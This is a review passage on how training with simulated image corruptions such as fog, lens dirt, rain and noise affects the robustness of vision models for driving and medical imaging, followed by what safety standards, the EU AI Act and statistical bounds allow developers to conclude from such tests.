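*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced *Foggy Cityscapes*, which uses the standard fog formula to add fog at five densities to clear photographs. The researchers selected 550 photographs on which the simulation worked well and collected 101 real foggy road scenes for testing.

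*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the same kind of test. It fine-tunes a clear-weather network on simulated fog, then compares it with the original network in real fog. This is a good design because the fine-tuning uses no real fog, so any gain must come from the simulated fog.

An earlier study, *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018), trained a network on simulated fog together with unlabeled photographs of real fog, and reports a significant improvement in dense real fog. The improvement can't be credited to simulation alone, because the network also learned from real fog. But nobody had to label the foggy training images, which is slow and difficult work when the edges of objects are barely visible.

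Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, generated the scenes as well as the fog. Training on their 25,000 artificial images gave better results on real fog than earlier approaches, and combining them with the earlier data improved the results further.

Training on simulated fog can help in real fog, even though ImageNet-C's fog was a poor predictor. One likely reason is that the simulations used for training account for distance. The real test sets were small, though. The 2018 study had pixel labels for only 16 scenes of dense fog, and Hahner and colleagues tested on roads in and around Zurich. These tests can show that the method helps, but not how it performs across the fogs, roads and cameras that a car maker has to cover.

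### Generated dirt on the lens

Images from dirty lenses are difficult to collect. Uřičář and colleagues put dirt on a car's camera by hand, had drivers take the car out, and repeated this several times. This method can't capture the same moment through both a clean and a dirty lens, so researchers can't use it to measure exactly how much the dirt harms a vision system's performance.

They therefore generated dirt with a neural network called a CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired collections of clean and dirty images. One half of the network turns clean images into dirty ones, and the other turns dirty images into clean ones. The network is trained so that an image passed through both halves comes out nearly unchanged.

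Because a CycleGAN alters the whole picture, they added further steps to keep the changes to the dirty areas:

1. Generate a dirty version S of the clean image I.
2. Use another network to find the dirt in S, and soften the edges of the result to get a mask m, which is 0 for clean areas and 1 for opaque dirt.
3. Combine the two images as (1 − m) · I + m · S.

If a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the clean image and 0.2 in the dirty one, then at the thin edge of a mud splash, where the mask value m is 0.25, its final brightness is 0.65. The mask also shows where the dirt is, so nobody has to label it by hand.

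A second version, DirtyGAN, creates a new dirt pattern by blending the compressed descriptions of two existing ones, then changes the image only inside that pattern. Uřičář and colleagues don't expect the simpler version to work well for water, which lets some of the background through.

The researchers used the simpler version to make 10,000 pairs of clean and dirty images, then trained one segmentation network on the clean images and another on the dirty ones. The scores are mean overlaps.

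| Training images | Clean test images | Dirty test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.6% | 34.8% |
| Dirty | 52.1% | 48.2% |

Dirt lowered the clean-trained network's score by 21.8 points. Training on dirty images recovered 13.4 of those points, about three fifths, but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5 points. That drop might have been smaller if some of the training images had stayed clean. On Cityscapes, dirt lowered the clean-trained network's score from 38.1% to 26.6%, and training on dirty images raised the score on dirty images to 38.0%.

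The dirty test images came from the same generator as the training images, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on real mud. Another problem is that the labels trained the network to predict what was behind the dirt, and Uřičář and colleagues found its predictions less reliable in those areas. Where mud is opaque, the network can only infer what is hidden from the surroundings. It might reasonably predict that the road continues behind the mud and miss a child standing there.

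Another experiment in the same study did use real dirt. The team tested how well four networks could find the dirty areas in 2,000 real images. Finding these areas would let the car clean the lens or rely less on that part of the image.

| Training images | Score on real dirt |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
| 8,000 real, plus flipped and contrast-changed copies | 78.2% |
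| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.7% |

Generated dirt was a poor substitute for real dirt but a very useful addition to it. The third row shows that having twice as many training images accounts for only a small part of the gain. Non-experts couldn't tell the generated images from real ones, yet a network trained only on them did badly, so looking realistic to people isn't enough. Uřičář and colleagues suggest that the generated images lack the full variety of real dirt. Their real images also came from a limited range of situations, so the gain could be smaller for a car driven somewhere else.

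### Learned snow and rain on traffic signs

A learned generator can also search for the weather that is hardest for a classifier. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared this approach with AugMix on the simulated snow and rain of the CURE-TSR traffic signs. Their generator G turns a sign x and a weather setting z into a corrupted sign, and the ideal training goal is

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over z of L( f_θ(G(x, z)), y ) ]

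Finding the true maximum would take too long, so they tried three faster methods. One draws a single random z. Another draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss. The slowest takes ten steps, each changing z to raise the loss. The table shows results for models trained and tested at the highest severity. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

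| Training | Snow: accuracy | Snow: calibration error | Rain: accuracy | Rain: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Below 70% | Above 30 | 57.9% | Above 30 |
| AugMix | About 55% | 32 | 29.7% | 54.6 |
| One random setting | 76.1% | About 20 | 59.2% | 20–22 |
| Worst of ten settings | 76.2% | About 20 | 59.5% | 20–22 |
| Ten-step search | 75.8% | About 20 | 62.8% | 20.6 |

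AugMix did much worse than training on clean images alone, particularly in rain. The learned weather greatly improved calibration in both conditions, but it raised accuracy in heavy rain by only one to five points. After training at severity 2, accuracy in heavy rain was 66.1% with one random setting and 70.2% with the search.

The search needs about ten times as much work on the weather settings as a single random draw. In four comparisons at the highest severity, covering accuracy and calibration in snow and rain, the search was significantly better only for accuracy in rain. A developer could therefore start with random settings and run the search only if heavy rain remains a problem.

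The comparison is less fair to hand-written augmentation than it looks. AugMix contains no snow or rain, while the generator had presumably learned from the same kinds of snow and rain used in the test. The experiment also left out AugMix's agreement term and did not include a hand-written formula for snow or rain. The results show that training on the expected weather beats training on a general mixture, but this advantage may have little to do with whether a person or a network designed the weather.

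Learned generators are attractive mainly because they can copy weather from real photographs, but this study did not test that. The 70.2% score in heavy rain was measured on simulated rain.

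## What does the evidence from safety-critical applications show?

Results from driving and medical imaging studies mostly match those from the classification benchmarks. Training on a corruption protects well against that corruption and less well against others. Most of these studies measure recognition accuracy, but some driving studies also test whether a planned path leads to a collision in simulation.

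### Detecting objects on the road

An object detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or other object and names it. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested how well Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works on images with the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C. It measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or puts its boxes in the wrong place.

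On the road scenes of Cityscapes, the detector's AP fell from 36.4 on clean images to an average of 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of the clean score. On PASCAL VOC, which has simpler everyday photographs, the corrupted score was 60% of the clean one. The many small objects in Cityscapes probably explain part of the difference, but the PASCAL metric also counts less accurate boxes as correct.

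To make the detector more robust, Michaelis and colleagues added a repainted copy of every training image, as in Stylized-ImageNet. None of the 15 test corruptions was in the training set. AP on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, recovering about a fifth of what corruption had taken away, while AP on clean images stayed almost the same at 36.3. The method worked less well on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, where it raised AP by 2.2 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 1.7 on clean ones. A larger network trained without repainted images gained about five points on both.

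The repainted images helped more in the simulated fog of *Foggy Cityscapes*. In the densest fog tested, AP rose from 18.7 to 26.2, recovering about two fifths of the loss. That fog is still fairly thin: an object 25 metres away keeps 61% of its colour, compared with 22% in the stop-sign example. On real road images, the gain was 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night.

Average precision (AP) is only a rough measure of danger, because it gives a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same weight as one far down a side street.

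### Labelling every pixel

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2020) trained segmentation networks on clean Cityscapes images and tested them on 19 types of corruption. Xception-71, one of the best networks, had a mean overlap of 78.6% on clean images. This fell to 64.1% in simulated fog, 18.8% in snow and 14.9% under Gaussian noise, even though the noise average excluded the two highest severities.

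Realistic corruptions did less harm. Kamann and Rother simulated the blur of camera lenses, which grows towards the edges of the picture, and it lowered most networks' scores by only about two points. They also built a noise model in which dark pixels are noisier than bright ones, as in real cameras, and Xception-71 still scored 50.2% under it. This noise and standard Gaussian noise weren't matched in strength, so realism may not explain the difference. Even so, a score under standard Gaussian noise may not predict how a particular camera's noise will affect a network.

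Of the 12 networks, GSCNN scored highest on clean images and in fog (67.9%), but lowest under Gaussian noise (5.5%). A developer who chose a network by the first two results would have picked the one that was worst in noise.

Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), a team from the car supplier Bosch and Heidelberg University, then tried to improve robustness without training on any corruption. In *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, they paint every class in an image a random flat colour, so that all the road might be purple and all the cars green. They blend this picture with the original photograph:

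training image = α · painted image + (1 − α) · photograph

For some networks they drew α at random between 0.70 and 0.99, so little of the original texture remained. They treated half of each training batch this way. This is meant to make the network rely more on objects' shapes, because their texture and colour are no longer reliable. The table gives mean overlaps, first for the network trained on clean images and then for the one trained on painted images.

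| Test images | ResNet-50 | Xception-41 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 → 76.1% | 77.8 → 78.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.7 → 35.7% | 27.9 → 46.9% |
| Fog | 56.2 → 61.0% | 57.6 → 65.7% |
| Defocus blur | 55.2 → 53.5% | 54.9 → 54.2% |
| Snow | 12.9 → 10.6% | 18.2 → 19.3% |
| JPEG compression | 23.4 → 21.3% | 38.5 → 15.7% |

The method greatly improved results under noise, but it did not help with blur or snow. Kamann and colleagues suggest that blur smears the outlines the network has learned to use, and that strong JPEG compression adds false outlines. That could explain why Xception-41 lost more than half its score under JPEG compression. The result for Gaussian noise is slightly less impressive than it looks because, although the training images contained no noise, the team chose the range of α by testing on Gaussian noise.

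For ResNet-50, mean overlap on clean images fell by only half a point, but the network found a smaller share of the pixels in some important classes. That share fell from 81.7% to 76.5% for traffic lights, from 85.7% to 81.1% for traffic signs, and from 91.5% to 89.5% for people. Mean overlap also penalizes false alarms, so a drop in false alarms may have offset some of these losses. For a car, though, a missed traffic light is usually worse than a false one, so a developer would need to check each class separately.

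### From recognition to driving

Newer systems plan a path directly from camera images. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), at Wuhan University and the car maker Great Wall Motor, tested such planners, all built on vision-language models, in *GWMDriveVLA*. Their own planner, DriveBase+, receives a front camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command, and plans the car's path for the next four seconds.

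They scored plans on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. Its test set has 12,146 scenes, and the score for one plan is

score = 100 · N · D · (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and D is 1 if it stays within the drivable area. P measures progress along the route, T measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 87% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 94.6. A plan that runs into another car scores zero, however well it does on the other measures. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings.

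Fu and colleagues trained their planners in two stages. In the first, each planner learned to copy human drivers using clean, blurred and darkened images in equal proportions. In the second, which used reinforcement learning and only clean images, it tried several plans for each scene and learned to favour those with higher scores.

DriveBase+ scored 91.27 on clean images and averaged 90.78 on the five main test corruptions. The planner was trained on two of these, blur and darkening, at the same strength, but not on motion blur, JPEG compression or Gaussian noise. Fu and colleagues also tested fog, rain, snow and overexposure, and the planner averaged 89.66 across all seven unseen types.

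These figures mean little without comparison to a planner that had no corruption training. The fairest comparison is between two smaller planners that differ only in whether the first stage used corrupted images. The table also compares DriveBase+ with ReCogDrive-8B, a planner of similar size trained without the corrupted images.

| Test images | Small planner, clean training | Small planner, corruption training | ReCogDrive-8B | DriveBase+ |
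|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.02 | 91.05 | 90.91 | 91.27 |
| Blur (seen) | 86.60 | 89.65 | 89.24 | 90.88 |
| Darkening (seen) | 90.60 | 90.78 | 90.40 | 91.03 |
| Motion blur | 88.20 | 89.80 | 89.79 | 90.87 |
| JPEG compression | 89.69 | 89.91 | 89.77 | 90.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.88 | 90.23 | 90.47 | 90.72 |
| Fog | 88.39 | 89.06 | 88.70 | 89.33 |
| Rain | 88.87 | 88.89 | 89.06 | 89.21 |
| Snow | 85.72 | 86.02 | 85.09 | 86.02 |
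| Overexposure | 90.67 | 90.60 | 90.64 | 91.06 |
| Average of the seven unseen types | 88.77 | 89.22 | 89.07 | 89.66 |

Corruption training recovered about two thirds of the performance the small planner lost under the two corruptions used in training. On the seven types not used in training, it added 0.44 points on average, recovering about a fifth of the lost performance, and half of that gain came from motion blur. This is what we would expect if protection extends mainly to similar corruptions. When Fu and colleagues trained on darkening alone, most of the protection against both blur and motion blur disappeared.

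DriveBase+ beat ReCogDrive-8B by 0.59 points on the seven unseen corruption types. But it was already 0.36 points better on clean images, so only about 0.2 points of the lead reflect better robustness. Fu and colleagues report that DriveBase+ reduces the score lost under unseen corruptions by 32.6%, but that figure covers only motion blur, JPEG compression and noise. The reduction is about 12% over all seven types and about 7% over the four weather and lighting types.

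The advantage was larger under stronger versions of the corruptions seen in training. With a blur radius of 6 instead of the 4 used in training, DriveBase+ lost 1.3 points and ReCogDrive-8B lost 4.4. Part of the advantage came from adapting the vision-language model to the corrupted images, rather than training only the planner on top of it. This reduced the drop under strong blur and darkening by about 0.7 points, but made no measurable difference under strong versions of the unseen corruptions.

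When the team also trained on motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, the average loss in fog, rain, snow and overexposure fell by a further 0.3 points, although none of those four conditions was in the training. This agrees with the evidence that broader mixtures of corruptions transfer better, but the gain is small.

### What half a point means

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. When training was repeated with different random starts, scores on clean images had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The small planner's gain of 0.02 points in rain is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while its gain of three points under blur is clearly real. Using the correct answer to choose the best of six sampled plans raised DriveBase+'s score by 1.16 points, so a comparison between papers can easily be misleading if only one of them did this.

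A small drop in the average score can still matter for safety, because the average does not show whether a few plans failed or many got slightly worse. DriveBase+ lost about 0.5 points on the five main corruptions. If this loss came entirely from plans that fell from a typical score to zero, about one more in every 190 four-second plans would have failed. The loss could also come from slightly slower driving in many scenes, which would be harmless.

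A gain on one part of the score can also hide a loss on another. After reinforcement learning, the small planner with corruption training became less robust to blur. It lost 0.58 points through shorter time gaps and 0.28 through collisions, but gained back 0.29 by making more progress. Fu and colleagues conclude that the planner keeps making progress on blurred images by reducing its safety margin. Developers should therefore report collisions separately and repeat the corruption tests after every training stage.

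Scores on this scale also stay well above zero without a usable camera image. When Fu and colleagues replaced the image with plain grey, DriveBase+ still scored 53.0, because it received the car's motion and the navigation command. The camera therefore contributes about 38 points. Of those points, the planner lost about 1% on the five main corruptions, 4% on the seven unseen types and 14% in snow.

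Failures on clean images are also common by the standards of a real car. For one training run of DriveBase+, the team drew six plans for each scene, and 3.3% of the plans scored zero. About half of these caused a collision, and the other half left the drivable area. These failures are simulated, and other road users in NAVSIM keep to their recorded paths and don't brake or swerve to avoid the car. But they show that a planner can lose few points when images are corrupted and still be far from safe.

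NAVSIM also scores each four-second plan on its own, so mistakes can't build up over a longer drive. Fu and colleagues name Bench2Drive-Robust as a benchmark that tests how mistakes build up under degraded conditions, with the planner continuously controlling a simulated car. Their own corruption results don't cover this.

### The choice of planner

In bad weather, the choice of planner can affect the score more than corruption training does. AutoVLA, which uses three cameras, scored 89.48 on clean images but 59.22 in simulated fog and 56.87 in snow. Qwen-Drive scored 90.50 on clean images and 88.72 in snow, which is 2.7 points better than DriveBase+. Fu and colleagues used the released versions of AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive and didn't add corruption training. Snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs among 11 planners, so the ranking on clean images is an unreliable guide to the ranking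 in snow.

Corruption training carried over to other designs. It reduced AutoVLA's loss under the corruptions used in training by 1.3 points without lowering its score on clean images. It brought the path planned by OpenDriveVLA, another planner, half a centimetre closer to the human driver's. That is too little to affect safety, and distance from a human path is only indirectly related to collisions.

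*DriveSuprim* reaches a higher NAVSIM score on clean images, 93.5, by choosing from 8,192 prepared paths. Only 8% of the recorded paths turn by more than 30 degrees, so Yao and colleagues give the planner more practice at turning by rotating the camera view by up to 30 degrees and the correct path with it. They describe this augmentation as similar to corruption-based techniques, but it changes the label as well as the image. The rotated views added 0.7 points on a newer version of the NAVSIM score. This result is useful evidence about turning, but it doesn't show that the planner copes with fog or a dirty lens.

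### Test clips and checks on training data

Developers can test their own driving software on *DRIVE-C*, a set of video clips that Aher (2026) recorded from a car in Michigan. It has ten clean clips and 600 corrupted versions, made by applying 12 types of corruption to each clip at five severities. The types include glare, rain, low light, and objects or droplets on the lens. Every corrupted frame lines up exactly with its clean original, so developers can check how a system's output changes when only the image quality changes.

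The ten clips have no boxes or labelled regions, so they can't directly show whether a detector missed a pedestrian. They cover many kinds of image damage but very few places. Each lasts about four seconds, and all come from two days in April 2026, in sunny or cloudy weather.

Aher also tested whether a network could estimate how badly a clip was degraded. A car could use such estimates to decide when to slow down or rely on other sensors. The network's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true level of degradation. It did well on underexposure and motion blur, with correlations above 0.7, but failed on JPEG compression, defocus and sensor noise. Noise and compression can greatly reduce recognition accuracy, so a car can't rely on such a network to detect every harmful corruption.

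Another approach is to check the training images before training begins. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, propose this for software that recognises emergency vehicles. They compare the training set with two structured lists, one of things that can vary in the scene and one of image-quality conditions the model should handle. Gaps show developers where they need more images. The check can only find missing conditions that someone has put on the lists, and a complete training set does not guarantee that the model learned from it.

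### Medical images

Medical scanners and microscopes have their own kinds of corruption. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a benchmark of these corruptions, from 12 collections of medical images, choosing the corruptions separately for each kind of equipment. Microscope images get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves, and ultrasound images get speckle noise. Most collections also get general corruptions such as blur and changes in brightness.

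The effect of these corruptions depended heavily on the network. Averaged over the 12 collections, accuracy with every class weighted equally fell from 75.4% to 56.2% for a ResNet-50, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer. Both were pretrained on ImageNet, so the difference comes from their design or from what each learned in pretraining.

Di Salvo and colleagues then used the same corruptions for training. For each image, they randomly picked one corruption, or none, and a strength. They trained a ResNet-18 and measured the area under the curve (AUC). For a test with two outcomes, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one, which is 50% for guessing.

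They tested this training in two ways. In one, the training included every corruption type used in the test. In the other, it left out the whole family that the test corruption belonged to, such as all noises or all blurs. The table shows AUC on corrupted images and how many points each method added. RandAugment is a general method that applies randomly chosen transformations.

| Images | No augmentation | Test types in training | Test family left out | RandAugment |
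|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 73.4% | +12.7 | +8.5 | +6.7 |
| Skin lesions | 78.1% | +16.3 | +6.8 | +4.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 66.2% | +10.1 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 84.7% | +12.6 | +7.9 | +8.7 |
| Blood cells | 97.8% | +2.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Tissue microscopy | 82.8% | +9.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Average of all 12 collections | 84.1% | +9.2 | +4.0 | +3.9 |

Training on the expected corruptions produced more than twice the gain of RandAugment. But when the family of corruptions used in testing was left out of training, the average gain fell by more than half, and the specially designed corruptions did no better overall than RandAugment. They did better on five image collections, worse on six and the same on one. On tissue microscopy, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

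The comparison slightly favours RandAugment, because its changes to brightness, contrast and colour resemble some of the test corruptions. Even so, Di Salvo and colleagues overstate the left-out result when they present it as evidence that their method beats standard ones. Medical knowledge is useful for predicting which corruptions will occur, but if the prediction is wrong, a general method protects about as well.

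### Would these gains prevent missed diagnoses?

A higher AUC does not necessarily mean fewer missed diagnoses. In an invented example, a model gives two scans with tumours scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and two healthy scans 0.3 and 0.2. The hospital sends a patient for further tests if the score is above 0.5. If a scanner fault halves every score, the tumour scans get 0.40 and 0.35 and the healthy ones 0.15 and 0.10. The AUC is still 100%, because both tumour scans score higher than both healthy ones, but the hospital misses both tumours. To rule this out, a study has to report how many diseased cases fall below the threshold that doctors would use.

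*MedMNIST-C* also uses only artificial corruptions, so its results don't show how a model would perform on another hospital's equipment. That hospital's scanner can differ in resolution, contrast and software all at once, and its patients may differ too. Di Salvo and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted augmentation beat general methods on naturally different sets of tissue images. Those tests are closer to using a model in a new hospital, but they note that the work covered only a small part of medicine.

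*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, reports that Mårtensson and colleagues tested a model on brain scans from several groups of patients. The model performed much worse when the scanners and scanning procedures differed from those in the training data. Experts also disagree about where a tumour ends, so the outlines treated as correct in such datasets combine several experts' opinions. A small change in a segmentation score may therefore be no larger than the disagreement between two doctors.

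Later benchmarks cover more tasks. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that work with both images and text on high-resolution medical images with seven types of corruption at five severities. Its corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and compression, are less specific to particular equipment than those of *MedMNIST-C*.

*RobustMedSAM* (2026) covers the segmentation of organs and lesions with 12 types of corruption, including a stepwise motion artefact that imitates a patient moving during an MRI scan. The study separates six familiar datasets from six held-out ones, which is useful, but a held-out dataset isn't always very different from the familiar ones. For example, ISIC 2018, a held-out set of skin lesion images, comes from the same series of competitions as ISIC 2016, a familiar set. The model also receives points that the researchers have placed inside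 the correct region, so the test measures how well it outlines a lesion that someone has already found and can't show whether it would have missed the lesion.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main studies and whether their training and test corruptions overlap. Only the two planning studies include collisions in their scores, and those collisions are simulated. All the studies used research models, so they are not direct evidence about any car or medical device in use.

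| Study | Task | Corruptions in training | Corruptions in the test | Overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | Detecting objects | None (repainted images added) | 15 types, simulated fog, real weather and night | None | Detection accuracy |
| Kamann and Rother | Labelling road scenes | None | 19 types | None | Overlap with true regions |
| Kamann and colleagues | Labelling road scenes | None (recoloured images added) | 16 types | None, but Gaussian noise guided the settings | Overlap with true regions |
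| Fu and colleagues | Planning a path | Blur, darkening | Nine types | Two of nine | Simulated driving score, including collisions |
| Yao and colleagues | Planning a path | None (rotated views added) | None | Not applicable | Simulated driving score, including collisions |
| Di Salvo and colleagues | Classifying medical images | Types specific to the equipment | Types specific to the equipment | Complete, or whole family left out | AUC |

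## What can developers and regulators conclude about safety?

Augmentation results can support the claim that a system copes with the corruptions its developers trained and tested it on. They give much weaker evidence about other corruptions. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument about conditions the developers did not identify, and that argument has to rest mostly on safeguards other than augmentation.

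For the stop-sign classifier, the developers would start from the operational design domain, for instance German roads by day and night with at least 50 metres of visibility. They would list everything that can degrade an image there, such as rain, fog, low sun, lens dirt and sensor noise, and record how severe and frequent each one is. They would then train the classifier on each corruption, test it on real images of that corruption where they can, and compare the miss rate with a limit set beforehand.

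A hypothetical risk budget shows why that isn't enough. Suppose the developers accept at most 100 missed signs per million, where a miss means the car never recognises the sign as it approaches. They have no evidence about unlisted conditions, so they assume the classifier misses every sign in those conditions.

| Conditions | Share of signs | Miss rate | Misses per million signs |
|---|---|---|---|
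| Clear | 97% | 0.001% | 9.7 |
| Listed corruptions | 2.9% | 0.1% | 29 |
| Unlisted corruptions | 0.1% | 100% (assumed) | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,039, ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the last row. If better augmentation halved the miss rate under listed corruptions, it would prevent only about 15 misses per million. But if another safeguard made the car slow down or stop safely in 95% of the unlisted cases, the last row would fall to 50 and the total to 89.

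Assuming a 100% miss rate is pessimistic, since broadly trained models keep some of their accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions. A developer could use a lower rate, but would have to justify it as well as the 0.1%.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle the situation adequately. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. A type of fog that nobody tested, and that makes the classifier fail, is an unknown hazardous scenario.

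*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure from the point of view of engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm. Developers choose an overall criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and break it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. They then test the system against those targets in simulation, on a test track or on the road. Under this scheme, developers can use augmentation to reach a target, but they need the test result as evidence that the system has reached it.

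A newer standard, ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), developers who follow it should consider the safety-related properties and weaknesses of their datasets, presumably including any artificially corrupted images. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for assuming that someone has already converted the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody can take that conversion for granted for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand back control in others. The limit of 100 misses per million in the invented budget has the same weakness, because nothing connects it to a number of crashes.

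The EU's AI Act gives developers even less to test against. Its robustness provision, *Article 15* (on the European Commission's website), requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this, but doesn't mention augmentation or a maximum error rate. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A single figure could hide a failure in fog, so a separate figure for each listed corruption would be more useful.

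Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

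Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The EU's product-safety laws on vehicles and civil aviation are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a short list of the Act's articles applies to Section B products, and Article 15 is not on it, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle and aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of the aviation regulation and moved machinery into Section B.

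| Product | How Article 15 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as those that manage road traffic | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A, where the 2024 Act put medical devices | Directly, but the Commission may limit it where other EU law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new safety requirements in the machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
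| Cars and aircraft | Only through future vehicle and aviation rules | Depends on those rules |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the first date, which was originally 2 August 2026. The 2028 date appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by ERTICO, a European transport partnership. ERTICO lists vehicle safety components as an example of what the rules will cover in 2028, but this doesn't mean that Article 15 will bind car makers directly.

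### What 15 passed tests can show

Suppose a model passes a test on each of 15 corruption types, where passing means that its accuracy stays above a set limit. Treat the 15 as independent random draws from all the types its camera could meet, and let p be the share of those types on which the model would fail. The chance of 15 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

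(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So a system with a perfect score could still fail on almost one type in five. A single failure among the 15 would raise the bound to 28%.

| Types tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of types the model would fail |
|---|---|
| 15 (as in ImageNet-C) | 18% |
| 25 (with the ten dissimilar types of ImageNet-C-bar) | 11% |
| 49 (as in the vision-language benchmark by Saxena and colleagues) | 6% |
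| 299 | 1% |

Testing on more photographs doesn't lower the bound. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted images, enough to measure accuracy on each type of corruption very precisely, but they cover only 15 types.

The most basic reason real corruption types are not independent draws is that researchers chose ones they could think of and program, rather than drawing them at random. No complete list exists to draw from, and even the number of types depends on whether wet snow and dry snow count as one or two.

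The corruption types also resemble one another. Laugros and colleagues' matrix shows that training on one kind of noise protects well against the others, so passing all three noise tests is hardly more informative than passing one. In the extreme case, if all the types within each of ImageNet-C's four groups passed or failed together, there would be only four independent draws, and the upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

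The bound is even less reliable if developers choose their augmentation by its score on the same 15 corruption types, because the tests are then no longer new. It could also be too pessimistic, since some of the strongest severities in ImageNet-C may be harsher than anything in a particular design domain. The 18% is still a useful check on overconfidence, because 15 passes would prove little even with ideal sampling, but for these reasons it does not estimate any real car's failure rate.

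The share of corruption types on which a model fails can also differ greatly from the share of driving time those types affect. A model that fails on one type in 100 is dangerous if that type is low sun, and much less so if it is volcanic ash.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

Developers can count hours instead of types. If test cars drive N representative hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N per hour. For 100,000 hours, the bound is about one failure per 33,000 hours. This calculation also assumes independence, which weather violates because a hundred cars in the same valley all drive through the same fog. Even a very large number of summer testing hours in Arizona would give almost no evidence about November in Hamburg.

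The same drives can give a rough estimate of how often unlisted corruptions occur. The developers record every episode of degraded images and sort the episodes by type. A standard statistical formula, the Good-Turing estimate, then gives the chance that the next episode will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of episodes)

Suppose the cars record 1,000 episodes, and 12 types of corruption appear only once. The chance that the next episode is of a new type is then about 1.2%. If degraded images occur in 5% of driving time and the episodes last about equally long, unlisted corruptions take up roughly 0.06% of driving. A developer would need this kind of evidence to support the 0.1% in the sign budget. The estimate is valid only if the drives are representative and someone notices the degraded images.

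Developers can estimate the miss rate under an unlisted corruption by leaving a whole family of corruptions, such as all the blurs, out of training and then testing on that family. They repeat this for every family. In Di Salvo and colleagues' tests on medical images, leaving the test family out of training cut the average gain from training on corrupted images by more than half.

When developers test a model on families of corruption held out of training, the worst result matters more for a safety case than the average, because a corruption nobody listed could be just as unlike the training images. But the test can only hold out corruptions that somebody has thought of, and the final model will normally train on all the families, so it isn't quite the model that the developers tested.

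### Detecting degraded images while driving

A car that detects degraded images can slow down or prompt the driver to take over, whatever caused the degradation. Detectors of this kind have had mixed results in tests. The lens-dirt detector of Uřičář and colleagues did badly on real dirt when trained only on generated dirt, and Aher's network missed several harmful corruptions. Because both detectors learned from examples, they can have the same trouble with unfamiliar corruptions as the classifiers they are supposed to protect.

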